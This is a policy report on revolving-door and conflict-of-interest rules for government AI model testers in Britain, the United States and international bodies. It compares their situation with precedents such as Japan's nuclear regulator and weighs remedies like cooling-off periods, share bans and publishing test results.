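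Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on former ministers and the most senior officials. According to the UK government's *ACOBA's closure* (2025), former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, while the Civil Service Commission advises on officials at director-general level and above. Its advice normally goes to the prime minister, who makes the final decision.

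The change made little difference to anyone below that level, because their own department decides on their application. Stuart (2025) wrote in *Advising on exits*, as head of the Civil Service Commission, that departments handle the vast majority of applications. The Commission (2025) told departments to expect further information about audits of how they apply the rules. The rules contain no mention of fines, and when the Commission learns of a breach, its main sanction is to publish the breach.

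### Four people who went to Anthropic

Four people who took jobs at Anthropic faced widely varying conditions. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) set the conditions for Rishi Sunak and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set them for Daisy McGregor and James Lowe.

| Person | Last government post | Main limits on dealing with the government |
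|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister | No lobbying and no contact on his own initiative until July 2026 |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Downing Street chief of staff | No lobbying for two years; no direct contact unless the government starts it |
| Daisy McGregor | Deputy director, AI international policy | No contact for three months; limited lobbying ban for one year |
| James Lowe | Head of AI engineering | None beyond the standard duty not to use privileged information |

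Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) concluded that the job could not reasonably be seen as a reward. Sunak had met Anthropic's chief executive at a group discussion in 2023 but had not met the company privately, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to it. He said Anthropic had approached him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. Fourteen months had passed since he last saw confidential government information.

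ACOBA was more worried about what Sunak could do for Anthropic next. It limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time in office, and barred him from advising on British government contracts. These limits ran for two years from when he left office in July 2024, so they covered only about the first nine months of the job. His duty not to use privileged information has no end date. ACOBA also attached conditions to a similar job he took at Microsoft.

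McGregor started in Anthropic's policy division 18 days after leaving DSIT. She was not allowed to lobby for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular, or to help it win contracts unfairly. But after three months without contact, she could build relationships with officials and work on a recent memorandum of understanding between Anthropic and the government. That memorandum covers Anthropic's cooperation with the AI Security Institute on evaluating models, so she could work on the company's relationship with the government body that tests its models.

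ACOBA gave Booth-Smith much less freedom in his external affairs job than DSIT gave McGregor. Two cases are too few to tell whether this is because an independent committee is stricter than a department judging its own staff or because Booth-Smith had held a far more powerful post.

### Whether the rules reach the institute's testers

The institute is part of a government department, so the rules should cover its employees. A tester who had examined OpenAI's models would have had official dealings with the company, so would need permission to join it. The tester might also need permission to join Anthropic if they had learned commercially sensitive information about OpenAI from the tests.

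No public evidence shows how often this has happened. DSIT published decisions only for the two lower grades of the senior civil service and their equivalents, so its lists would normally leave out a more junior researcher. Its 2025 list contains six people, and DSIT (2026) added four for the first three months of the next year. None of the ten job titles mentions the institute, but a title may not show where someone worked. The government may have approved moves by the institute's technical staff, conditionally or not, and published nothing about them.

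Lowe's case suggests how a department might treat a technical specialist. He left government on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. DSIT told him to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve Anthropic while he was still in government, not to use privileged information afterwards, and to check the rules before taking other jobs. It did not bar him from lobbying, which is reasonable for an engineer whose new job probably involved none.

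However, this approach would do little about the main risk with testers. The most useful thing a tester could bring to a frontier lab is knowledge of how the government tests models, or of weaknesses in a competitor's safeguards, and a ban on lobbying does not stop a tester from sharing either. A duty of confidentiality forbids this, but the government would struggle to detect a breach, as the EBA did with Farkas. A waiting period would help more, because tests and models change quickly, but it would also make the institute a less attractive place to work.

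Cabinet Office guidance treats a return to a former profession as less of a concern, because the person already knew the field before entering government. This makes sense for general expertise, but it is less convincing for someone who leaves a frontier lab, spends two years testing its competitors' models and then goes back, because they return with knowledge of those models that the lab could not have obtained otherwise.

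## The United States: appointments and departures at the federal AI testing centre

In April 2026 the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute chose a director who had most recently worked at Anthropic, then dropped him within days. The centre's first director had already left and joined Anthropic.

### The centre and the companies it tests

The US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Joe Biden's instructions. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but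 it was still testing advanced models.

Companies give the centre access voluntarily. In its first year it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that the centre and the British institute later found security problems in both companies' systems.

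The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Companies can stop cooperating with the centre, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them even if none of its testers wants a job in industry.

### What federal law forbids

Two sections of the US criminal code contain most of the relevant rules. Section 208 applies to people still in government, and section 207 to those who have left.

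| Rule | Who it covers | What it forbids | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interests (208) | Executive-branch employees, including part-time advisers | Taking a substantial part in a matter that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child or an organisation they work for or help to run | As long as the interest |
| Job talks (208) | The same people | Taking a substantial part in a matter that affects the finances of an organisation with which they are negotiating a job or have agreed one | From the start of negotiations |
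| Own cases (207) | Former executive-branch employees | Contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence a specific case, contract or agreement they worked on substantially | Permanently |
| Cases under their authority (207) | Former managers | The same, for cases under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Former agency (207) | Senior staff whose pay reached a threshold | Contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf to influence any official action | One year |

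Darleen Druyun, the Air Force official who favoured Boeing, pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the rule on job talks. Breaching either section can lead to up to a year in prison, or up to five years if wilful. Officials can grant waivers from section 208. A 2012 law also requires staff who file public financial reports, most of them senior, to tell an ethics office within three working days of starting job negotiations.

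American penalties are much harsher than Britain's, but departing staff are freer to choose their next job. Britain can make former officials wait before taking a post, but American officials do not normally need permission and can join a company the day after they leave. The one-year ban restricts only whom they contact, so they may advise new colleagues who deal with their old agency. The ban applies only above a pay threshold, which some officials stay below to avoid it and a junior tester may never reach.

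Section 207 also lets former officials give an agency purely scientific or technical information, under procedures the agency accepts. The exception is sensible for most scientists, but in AI testing the judgement a company most wants to influence may be a technical one, such as how well a safeguard works.

### The first director's move to Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly advised Biden on economic policy and, according to TIME, helped develop his executive order on AI. She became the institute's first director in February 2024 and left a year later, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

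Kelly was running the institute when it reached its testing agreement with Anthropic, so there is at least one official decision to examine. But the institute also made an agreement with OpenAI, and letting government testers examine a company's models does not obviously favour the company. A comparison of how thoroughly the institute tested the two companies' models would be better evidence, but nobody appears to have published one.

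The government does not appear to have published any restrictions specific to Kelly, but section 207 applied to her. If she took a substantial part in the agreement with Anthropic, as a director probably would, she is permanently barred from contacting the government on the company's behalf to influence that agreement. If her pay reached the threshold, she also could not lobby her old agency until February 2026. Neither rule prevented her from taking the job. The date when she and Anthropic first discussed it does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether section 208 ever required her to step aside from the institute's dealings with the company.

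### Collin Burns and the objection to Anthropic

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as the centre's director. Burns was a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. While he was completing the formalities of joining, the department picked Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a more specific report from The Washington Post that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

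Anthropic and the administration had already fallen out. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared it a supply-chain risk to national security. The White House might therefore have feared that Burns would favour his old employer, or it might not have wanted anyone from Anthropic.

There were good reasons to worry about bias, because Burns would have overseen tests of Anthropic, the company he had just left, and decided what everyone else at the centre tested. Officials were worried at the time that Mythos, Anthropic's new model, could help hackers. Federal ethics rules normally keep employees out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year. Without special permission, Burns would have had to stay away from some of the centre's most urgent work until about spring 2027. If he still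 held Anthropic shares, section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, would have required him to sell them, obtain a waiver or stay out even longer.

But officials could have weighed all this before they chose Burns, since his LinkedIn profile listed his job at Anthropic. None of these accounts mentions an ethics official advising against the appointment. In September, a senior adviser to the centre joined the board that controls OpenAI, apparently without having to give up his government post. The comparison is imperfect because an adviser has less power than a director, and this one promised to stay out of all model tests. Still, the political quarrel is the likelier explanation for Burns's removal, although the case for it depends heavily on one newspaper's report.

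The reason matters because recusal and selling shares can reduce bias, but no agreement Burns could have signed would have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Researchers at frontier labs can plan around a cooling-off rule, but they cannot predict which company an administration will quarrel with, so some may decide that leaving a well-paid job for a government post is too risky.

Burns never ran the centre, so it is hard to measure what it lost. It gave up a leader who knew two of the companies it tests from the inside, but it also avoided an awkward problem with Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the Commerce Department later imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking abilities, and lifted them after about two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily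 strong". If a recent Anthropic employee had been in charge, critics would have had an obvious reason to doubt that finding.

### Chris Fall and the vacant post

Fall's background was mostly in government science. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and worked at the Office of Naval Research. He then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He did not have Burns's conflict of interest, but he resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the post.

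The department gave no reason at first, as Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*. An official then told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In April, however, the department's spokesman had presented Fall as the next director, with the "scientific leadership" the centre needed, and the statement Mitchell quoted did not mention a short term. None of these reports connects Fall's departure to a job in industry.

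Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of the centre. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November. Choosing a candidate without ties to frontier labs had removed one conflict of interest but left the centre without stable leadership. Keeping Burns might not have helped, since the White House would have distrusted his old employer.

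### A model tester on OpenAI's board

The best-documented move by a technical specialist is Paul Christiano's. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names him as the institute's head of AI safety. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security.

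On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, announced that Christiano was joining its board and the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. It described him as a senior adviser at the government's testing centre and said he would recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) refers to his government post in the past tense, so it is unclear how long he kept it.

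Section 208 helps to explain why the recusal was so broad. The law treats an organisation's financial interests as a conflict for anyone who sits on its board, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the company. A damaging test of a competitor's model could increase the value of that stake, so staying out of only the tests of OpenAI's models would not have been enough. But Christiano had joined the government to evaluate models, so the centre could keep him as an adviser only by giving up much of his expertise.

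In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15 per cent over the next three years. His views make deliberate leniency towards the industry less likely, but they are not evidence about any test he ran.

Section 208 would have required Christiano to stay out of matters affecting OpenAI's finances once he began negotiating for the board seat. Neither he nor the foundation said when those talks started or whether he worked on an OpenAI model that summer.

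Far less is known about his colleagues. The Associated Press reported departures from the centre but did not say how many people left or where they went. Britain publishes some decisions about officials' new jobs, but the United States has no equivalent list for the centre because most of its staff would not need permission to join a company. Nobody appears to have published how many of its testers came from frontier labs or later joined them.

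### Testers who report to the White House

Some of the centre's officials may be moving within the government instead. In October 2026 the administration planned to transfer three of them to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made the change necessary. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that centre staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

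The White House has a stake in the centre's test results. It wants American companies to lead in AI, and it has had a public dispute with one of them, so it could want a mild report on one company and a harsh one on another. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither group pointed to a finding that had changed.

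### Why secret results hide lenient testing

In June 2026 administration officials, including Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises The Wall Street Journal's account of the instruction, which followed fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order, and the centre would continue testing models internally.

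That order, signed on 2 June, required the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre had warned businesses in its reports about security flaws in Chinese models. He was concerned with American competitiveness and did not raise the testers' independence. The centre had still not resumed publication in November.

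Publishing a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard could help attackers, but secrecy makes favouritism almost impossible to detect. Suppose a tester who hopes to join a frontier lab spends two days on its model, when a colleague would have spent ten, and reports no serious problems. If the centre published its methods, other researchers could repeat the test or notice how little the tester had tried. When it publishes nothing, they see only that the company released the model, which it could have done whatever the test found.

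A later accident would not show who was at fault either. If criminals got past the model's safeguards, the tester might have missed the weakness, the company might have ignored a warning, or a senior official might have softened the report. Outsiders could not tell which without seeing the original report.

The reports the centre used to publish were only a partial check. The two evaluations Budd cited both concerned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and a tester hoping for a job at an American lab has no career reason to be lenient with those. Some of what the public learned about the centre's work with OpenAI and Anthropic came from the companies' own blog posts about security improvements they had made, and companies have much less reason to write about problems they have not fixed.

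Secrecy can also hurt honest testers. If someone accuses Christiano of favouring OpenAI, or the centre of being too lenient with Anthropic before the department lifted its export controls, neither can cite unpublished results in their defence. WHO had the same difficulty in 2009 while it kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret.

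## Which rules would suit AI inspectors

AI inspectors in Britain and the United States work under rules written for civil servants in general. Rules for nuclear, drug or food inspectors come closer to what they need, but AI inspectors have fewer possible employers, who pay far more than governments do, partly in shares. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, and a company can refuse to let them test its models.

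### What is different about testing AI

Few employers outside government need someone who can test the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have let government testers examine models early, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to American reviews before release. A tester who has examined models from all five has judged most of the companies likely to hire them. Recusal works badly in such a small market because a poor result for one company helps its rivals, one of which may be about to offer the tester a job.

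Frontier AI labs can pay far more than governments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a "technical talent allowance" to the civil service salaries of its technical staff (AISI, *Careers*). In 2025 it advertised technical jobs with total pay of about £65,000 to £145,000, and most US federal salaries were capped at $195,200. That June, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, about 50 times AISI's highest advertised pay. Few people at frontier labs earn that much, so the gap is probably smaller for a typical tester.

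A large pay gap makes even a small improvement in someone's job prospects valuable. For the hypothetical patent examiner, a 20-point rise in the chance of a private job was worth $12,000. If a job at a frontier lab is worth an extra $500,000, a rise of only 2.4 points is worth the same amount. If the lab prefers to hire testers who find serious faults, the pay gap gives testers a reason to be strict.

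A tester who hopes for a job that pays in shares also has a financial interest in the company before owning any of it, because a damaging report could reduce what those shares will be worth. Such awards can be large. OpenAI reportedly offered some staff $20 million or more in extra equity to stop them from joining a rival.

Testers' knowledge also goes out of date much faster than a nuclear inspector's knowledge of a reactor. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was already in use in June 2026, and the company launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Google DeepMind reportedly stops some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months after they leave, while paying their normal salaries. The company presumably thinks their knowledge loses much of its value to competitors in about that time.

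### When a company says no

In September 2026 Anthropic showed that it could decline a British test. It gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had not submitted the model to the UK's safety testing body before release, although it had given access to similar American organisations (Ross Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). This was the first time Anthropic had left the body out of its pre-release testing. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

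Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had checked them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". Anthropic had now declined twice within a month to submit a model, according to Ross Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

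The White House had dropped its request by 12 October. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Anthropic's refusal may have had nothing to do with how strictly the British institute had tested its earlier models. Even so, the institute, like the American centre, has to stay on good terms with the companies, and now with the American government too. Staff rules can't remove that pressure. Treaties give nuclear inspectors their access, and a company that wants to sell a new food additive in the EU has to submit studies of it. AI inspectors would need a similar legal right to examine models before personnel rules could do much for their independence.

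### Japan's ban on returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power

The British institute spent its first years in a department that also promoted the technology industry, and the American centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Japan had a similar arrangement for nuclear power before the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011. Its nuclear safety agency came under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power and lent the agency 354 of its employees. Inspectors who had been strict with a power plant might later have to return to a ministry that wanted the plant to run.

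After the accident the government planned a new regulator with a "no-return rule". Sekine reported in *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* (February 2012) that the first version would bind only seven senior officials out of 485. METI staff would fill more than 70 per cent of the posts at first, and the government feared they would refuse to join if they could never go back. The regulator expected to recruit only 12 people of its own in its first year.

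There was also a discouraging precedent. A similar rule applied to the most senior officials of Japan's Financial Services Agency when it separated from the Finance Ministry in 1998, but one of them returned to the ministry in 2009.

Parliament made the nuclear rule much stricter. The law of June 2012 barred all the regulator's staff, junior as well as senior, from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear power. The text is in the Cabinet Secretariat's collection of relevant clauses and resolutions, *関連条文、附帯決議等*. For the first five years, the law allowed exceptions for unavoidable reasons, with account taken of the person's motivation and aptitude. A lower-house committee wanted the regulator to follow the spirit of the rule even during those years. An upper-house committee wanted it to avoid damaging staff motivation and to keep recruitment in mind.

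The clause covered moves to ministries but not to companies. The same law directed the government to recruit actively from companies, universities and research institutes, and to improve staff pay. It also placed the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, under the Environment Ministry, with a chair and commissioners who exercise their authority independently, according to an English text from the regulator.

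A ban on job moves does not stop an official from passing on documents while still in post. This gap in the rule became obvious within months of the regulator's opening in September 2012. On 22 January 2013 a senior official, Tetsuo Nayuki, gave the operator of the Tsuruga nuclear plant a draft report on geological faults beneath it, about a week before the report was due to be published. The regulator removed him, according to The Japan Times' *Senior NRA official axed over data leak* (2013).

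The people who applied the rule were unsure what it covered. In September 2015 Yasuhiro Shimizu, who ran the regulator's secretariat, wrote in his reply to a government review that the regulator still had to decide which government bodies counted as promoting nuclear power, and whether staff could move to one by way of another department (清水, 2015, *3年以内の見直しについて（回答）*). According to *新しい規制組織の要件*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, the regulator adopted a policy on how to apply the rule later that month.

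Shimizu also warned that he could not see where enough mid-career staff with government experience would come from, and asked for a steady supply from other ministries. The rule allowed this because it restricted only where staff went next. From the summer of 2022, former METI officials held the secretariat's top three posts, according to RNA News' *Credible nuclear regulation needs independence, transparency*.

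That summer the secretariat held private talks with METI about letting reactors run for longer. In *原子力規制庁・資源エネルギー庁の運転期間延長事前検討問題*, Hajime Matsukubo (松久保, 2023) compiled a timeline of the talks for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a campaign group. The meetings and calls began on 28 July, four weeks before the prime minister asked officials to consider the idea and two months before the regulator's own commissioners told staff to approach METI. The secretariat acknowledged the talks only after the group published internal documents in December. In January a secretariat employee collected a set of METI's papers from a ministry official at a Tokyo railway station, because the secretariat had thrown away its own copies, which had notes on them.

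The government later removed from the nuclear safety law the rule that reactors should normally close after 40 years. In *劣化する原子力規制*, a presentation for Friends of the Earth Japan, Kanna Mitsuta (満田, 2026) counts this among several changes that suited the industry. The timeline is good evidence that the regulator and METI worked together privately. It does not show that the former METI officials changed the regulator's position, since the prime minister supported the idea and the regulator had published its view on operating periods in July 2020, two years before the three officials held the top posts.

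The regulator has also been taking in people from the companies it oversees. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by Matsukubo's group, reports that secondments from private employers have risen significantly since 2012. Some secondees work in the department that licenses plants. They are barred from handling matters related to their employer, and the group accepts that they are not a particularly high share of the 1,064 staff. But a secondee normally returns to the company afterwards, and Parliament stopped officials from returning to METI in the same way.

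The regulator is now reconsidering the rule because it needs staff. In a draft staffing strategy of 2 September 2026 (原子力規制庁, *原子力規制委員会人事戦略の策定*), the secretariat reported that about half the staff were 50 or older. Only 16 per cent of recent mid-career applicants wanted to review or inspect plants, the regulator's central work. IAEA reviewers had recommended that year that the government help the regulator's staff move between jobs. The secretariat proposed more exchanges with ministries and companies, and a study of the problems the no-return rule causes. It blamed the shortage mainly on a shrinking population and competition for scientists, so the rule is at most part of the cause.

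A rule like Japan's would stop AI testers from moving to government teams that attract AI investment or promote AI companies. It would have applied most directly to the plan to transfer three officials from the American testing centre to the White House, which wants American companies to lead in AI. But it would not stop testers from moving to frontier labs, which is more likely. It would also be harder on an institute of about 100 people than on a regulator ten times the size, because a small institute has few other posts to offer its staff. Britain moved its institute from the technology department to the Cabinet Office but did not limit where its staff could go next.

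### Seven remedies compared

| Remedy | What it is meant to prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of job talks, with immediate recusal | Favours to a company that is already recruiting the inspector | Lost working time |
| Ban on shares in tested companies | A personal gain from a good test result | Recruits may have to give up a fortune |
| Paid cooling-off period | Quick moves and the use of fresh inside knowledge | Pay for people who are not working |
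| Limit on length of service | Growing too close to the companies | Every inspector has to look for another job |
| Long protected career | Dependence on the next employer | Higher pay and the risk of outdated skills |
| Two independent testers for each model | Leniency by one person | Nearly twice as much testing work |
| Published results | Leniency that nobody outside can see | Possible help to attackers |

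Requiring inspectors to disclose job talks is the least burdensome remedy and the easiest to justify. The evidence for it comes mostly from individual cases, such as those of the Gulf inspector and Adam Farkas, who both kept doing their usual work during job talks. An AI inspector should give notice at the first serious contact, because waiting for a formal offer would leave weeks of testing exposed to a conflict of interest. Because the market has so few companies, recusal should normally cover all model tests, as Paul Christiano's did at the American centre.

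Requiring inspectors to give notice of job talks cannot deal with bias towards firms where they only hope to work. US patent examiners favoured even nearby firms that never hired them, so some of their bias probably began before any job talks.

A ban on owning shares removes a conflict of interest that recusal handles badly, because almost any test could affect the value of a large holding. Ian Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic shares suggests that a ban is workable, though Anthropic's later rise in value shows how much money a seller can miss out on. Shares in private companies can also be hard to sell quickly. American tax law lets federal employees postpone tax on the gain when they have to sell to avoid a conflict of interest, and other countries could copy this. The ban should cover options and any shares that a former employer has promised but not yet delivered.

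A paid cooling-off period delays the reward for pleasing a company and gives inside knowledge time to become outdated. DeepMind's paid waits are some evidence that six to 12 months is a sensible length for AI. However, the studies of American cooling-off laws found that state commissioners with stricter rules served for less time and had less expertise. Paying people while they wait should reduce these side effects, but none of those studies tested this.

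A limit on length of service suits AI inspectors badly. At the IAEA it brings in people with newer knowledge, which AI testing also needs. But AI testers can already leave for well-paid jobs, so a government would be forcing out the few who wanted to stay. Moving testers from one company's models to another's would prevent much of the familiarity with a company that a limit is meant to prevent, without ending anyone's job.

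A long protected career lets an inspector ignore outside offers, although the evidence for it is mostly indirect and the pay gap would still tempt some inspectors. It also risks leaving inspectors with outdated knowledge, and Japan's ageing regulator is a warning of this. An AI inspector who spent 20 years in government without working on new models would be less useful than a recent recruit, so a protected career would have to include regular research time and perhaps spells at universities. AISI offers five days for learning and development, which is far too little.

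Assigning two testers to each model works better than the other remedies when nobody knows which testers are compromised. Suppose an honest tester would find and report 80 per cent of a model's serious weaknesses, and a lenient one only 30 per cent. If they worked independently, the pair would report 86 per cent, because both would leave out the same weakness only 14 per cent of the time. Differences between their reports would also give managers a reason to ask questions. Two lenient testers would report only 51 per cent, so the pair should have different career histories and preferably different employers.

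These figures are invented, and real testers often miss the same things. But the contrast between patent examiners, who work largely alone, and SEC lawyers, who share their cases, supports the same conclusion. Britain and the United States have already checked each other's work by testing the same companies' models. The White House's request in September 2026 would have let American officials see new models first and decide when the British could start testing them.

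Publication makes leniency easier to detect, and the American centre lost that check when officials halted its reports. A testing body could withhold the details of how to defeat a safeguard and still publish how many days it spent on each model, which kinds of test it ran and how many serious problems it found. It could release the withheld details once the company had fixed the problems. Companies might dislike even this, and while testing is voluntary they can respond by refusing access.

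### What a paid cooling-off period would cost

An inspectorate with 100 inspectors earning an average of $150,000 a year would have a normal payroll of $15 million. If 20 inspectors left every year and it paid each leaver's old salary for 12 months while they stayed away from AI companies, it would spend another $3 million a year (20 × $150,000).

Both the salary and the number of leavers are assumptions. If a fifth of the staff left each year, 64 per cent of any group would remain after two years. That is close to the 67 per cent retention rate Nolan gives for people OpenAI had hired over the previous two years.

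| Change to the assumptions | Annual cost | Share of normal payroll |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | 20% |
| Only the eight who want to join AI companies have to wait | $1.2 million | 8% |
| The wait lasts six months | $1.5 million | 10% |
| Forty people leave each year | $6 million | 40% |
| The inspectorate matches a company salary of $750,000 | $15 million | 100% |

The most important assumption is whether the inspectorate pays the old salary or matches the company's. At the old salary, the scheme would cost less than 4 per cent of a budget like the British institute's, which is about $80 million a year. Matching the company's salary would double the payroll, even at the British institute. The American centre, with $10 million, could not afford the 100 inspectors even without the scheme.

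The cheaper version saves the inspectorate money by leaving inspectors to bear most of the cost. An inspector with a $750,000 offer would receive $150,000 during the wait and give up $600,000. If all 20 leavers had such offers, together they would lose $12 million a year, four times what the inspectorate would spend. Applicants would notice this before they joined, so it would make sense to apply the full 12 months only to people who had recently tested the new employer's models or its competitors', and to count any time they had already spent away from testing towards the wait, as the European Banking Authority now can.

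### Conflict rules on the UN and EU scientific panels

Two official international panels already advise on AI, though neither inspects companies as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. The 2025 resolution that created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The resolution does not bar people who work for companies.

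Disclosure on its own has not satisfied critics. In 2026 a Tech Policy Press article argued that the panel's preliminary report did not establish its independence. WHO learned in 2009 that readers cannot judge an adviser's interests without seeing the disclosure form.

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for its scientific panel. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, and must declare their interests publicly. The panel supports the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can alert the office to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The stricter rules make sense because an alert could lead to an investigation of one company.

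Much depends on how the Commission interprets "independent". The word clearly excludes an employee of a frontier lab, but it is less clear whether it excludes a professor whose laboratory relies on computing time from a cloud company that also sells AI. EFSA and its critics have argued about this sort of tie for more than a decade. Both AI panels are too new for anyone to have compared their advice with their members' interests.

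Research on capture in AI policy suggests that such ties deserve attention. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academics. Seven described cultural capture, in which policymakers defer to people in industry because of their status. The experts were describing their concerns, and the interviews do not measure how often these kinds of influence occur. Still, companies can use the two that experts mentioned most, agenda-setting and advocacy, without hiring officials.

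### Who would work for an international AI inspectorate

Proposals for international oversight of AI differ widely in how many inspectors they would need. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international body that would certify whether each country's own regulation met agreed standards. It would judge national regulators and leave them to deal with companies. It could have a fairly small staff, but its auditors would often have come from the regulators they judged and might expect to return to them. The problem the IAEA has with staff whose future employers are governments would then matter more than the pull of company salaries.

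*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers more direct methods, including inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. These inspections would need different people. A former data-centre engineer could check how many chips a site contains and how much power it uses. There are many more of these engineers than people who can judge a frontier model, and they have many more possible employers, so ordinary cooling-off rules would be easier to apply to them. An inspectorate could keep its strictest and most expensive rules for the smaller group who examine the models.

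Nationality would be a harder problem. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models come from the few countries whose companies build them, or have worked for those companies. The inspectorate would lose much of the available knowledge if it excluded them all, but other governments would doubt the results if it let them inspect companies from their own country. The White House has already shown that it considers access to American models its concern. Mixed teams, with at least one inspector who has no tie to the country or company, would be a reasonable compromise. The inspectorate should also pay every inspector from its regular budget, as the IAEA does, so that no inspector depends on a single government.

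### Whether strict rules would drive experts away

The best argument against strict rules is that governments would lose the people who make testing worthwhile. A long ban on recruits from industry would have kept Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung out of the British institute at first. EFSA found it harder to recruit specialists after it tightened its rules, even though scientists in its fields have far less to gain from leaving than AI researchers do. A test by independent testers who don't understand the model could be worse than no test, because the company could cite it as proof of safety.

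Pay may be a larger obstacle to recruitment than the lighter ethics rules, such as forms and recusals. A researcher who turns down a salary several times higher to work for a government has already accepted a much greater loss than those rules would impose. That reasoning does not extend to a rule that delays the person's next salary for a year. Some people would also accept lower pay for a few years, but not a rule that made it hard to go back.

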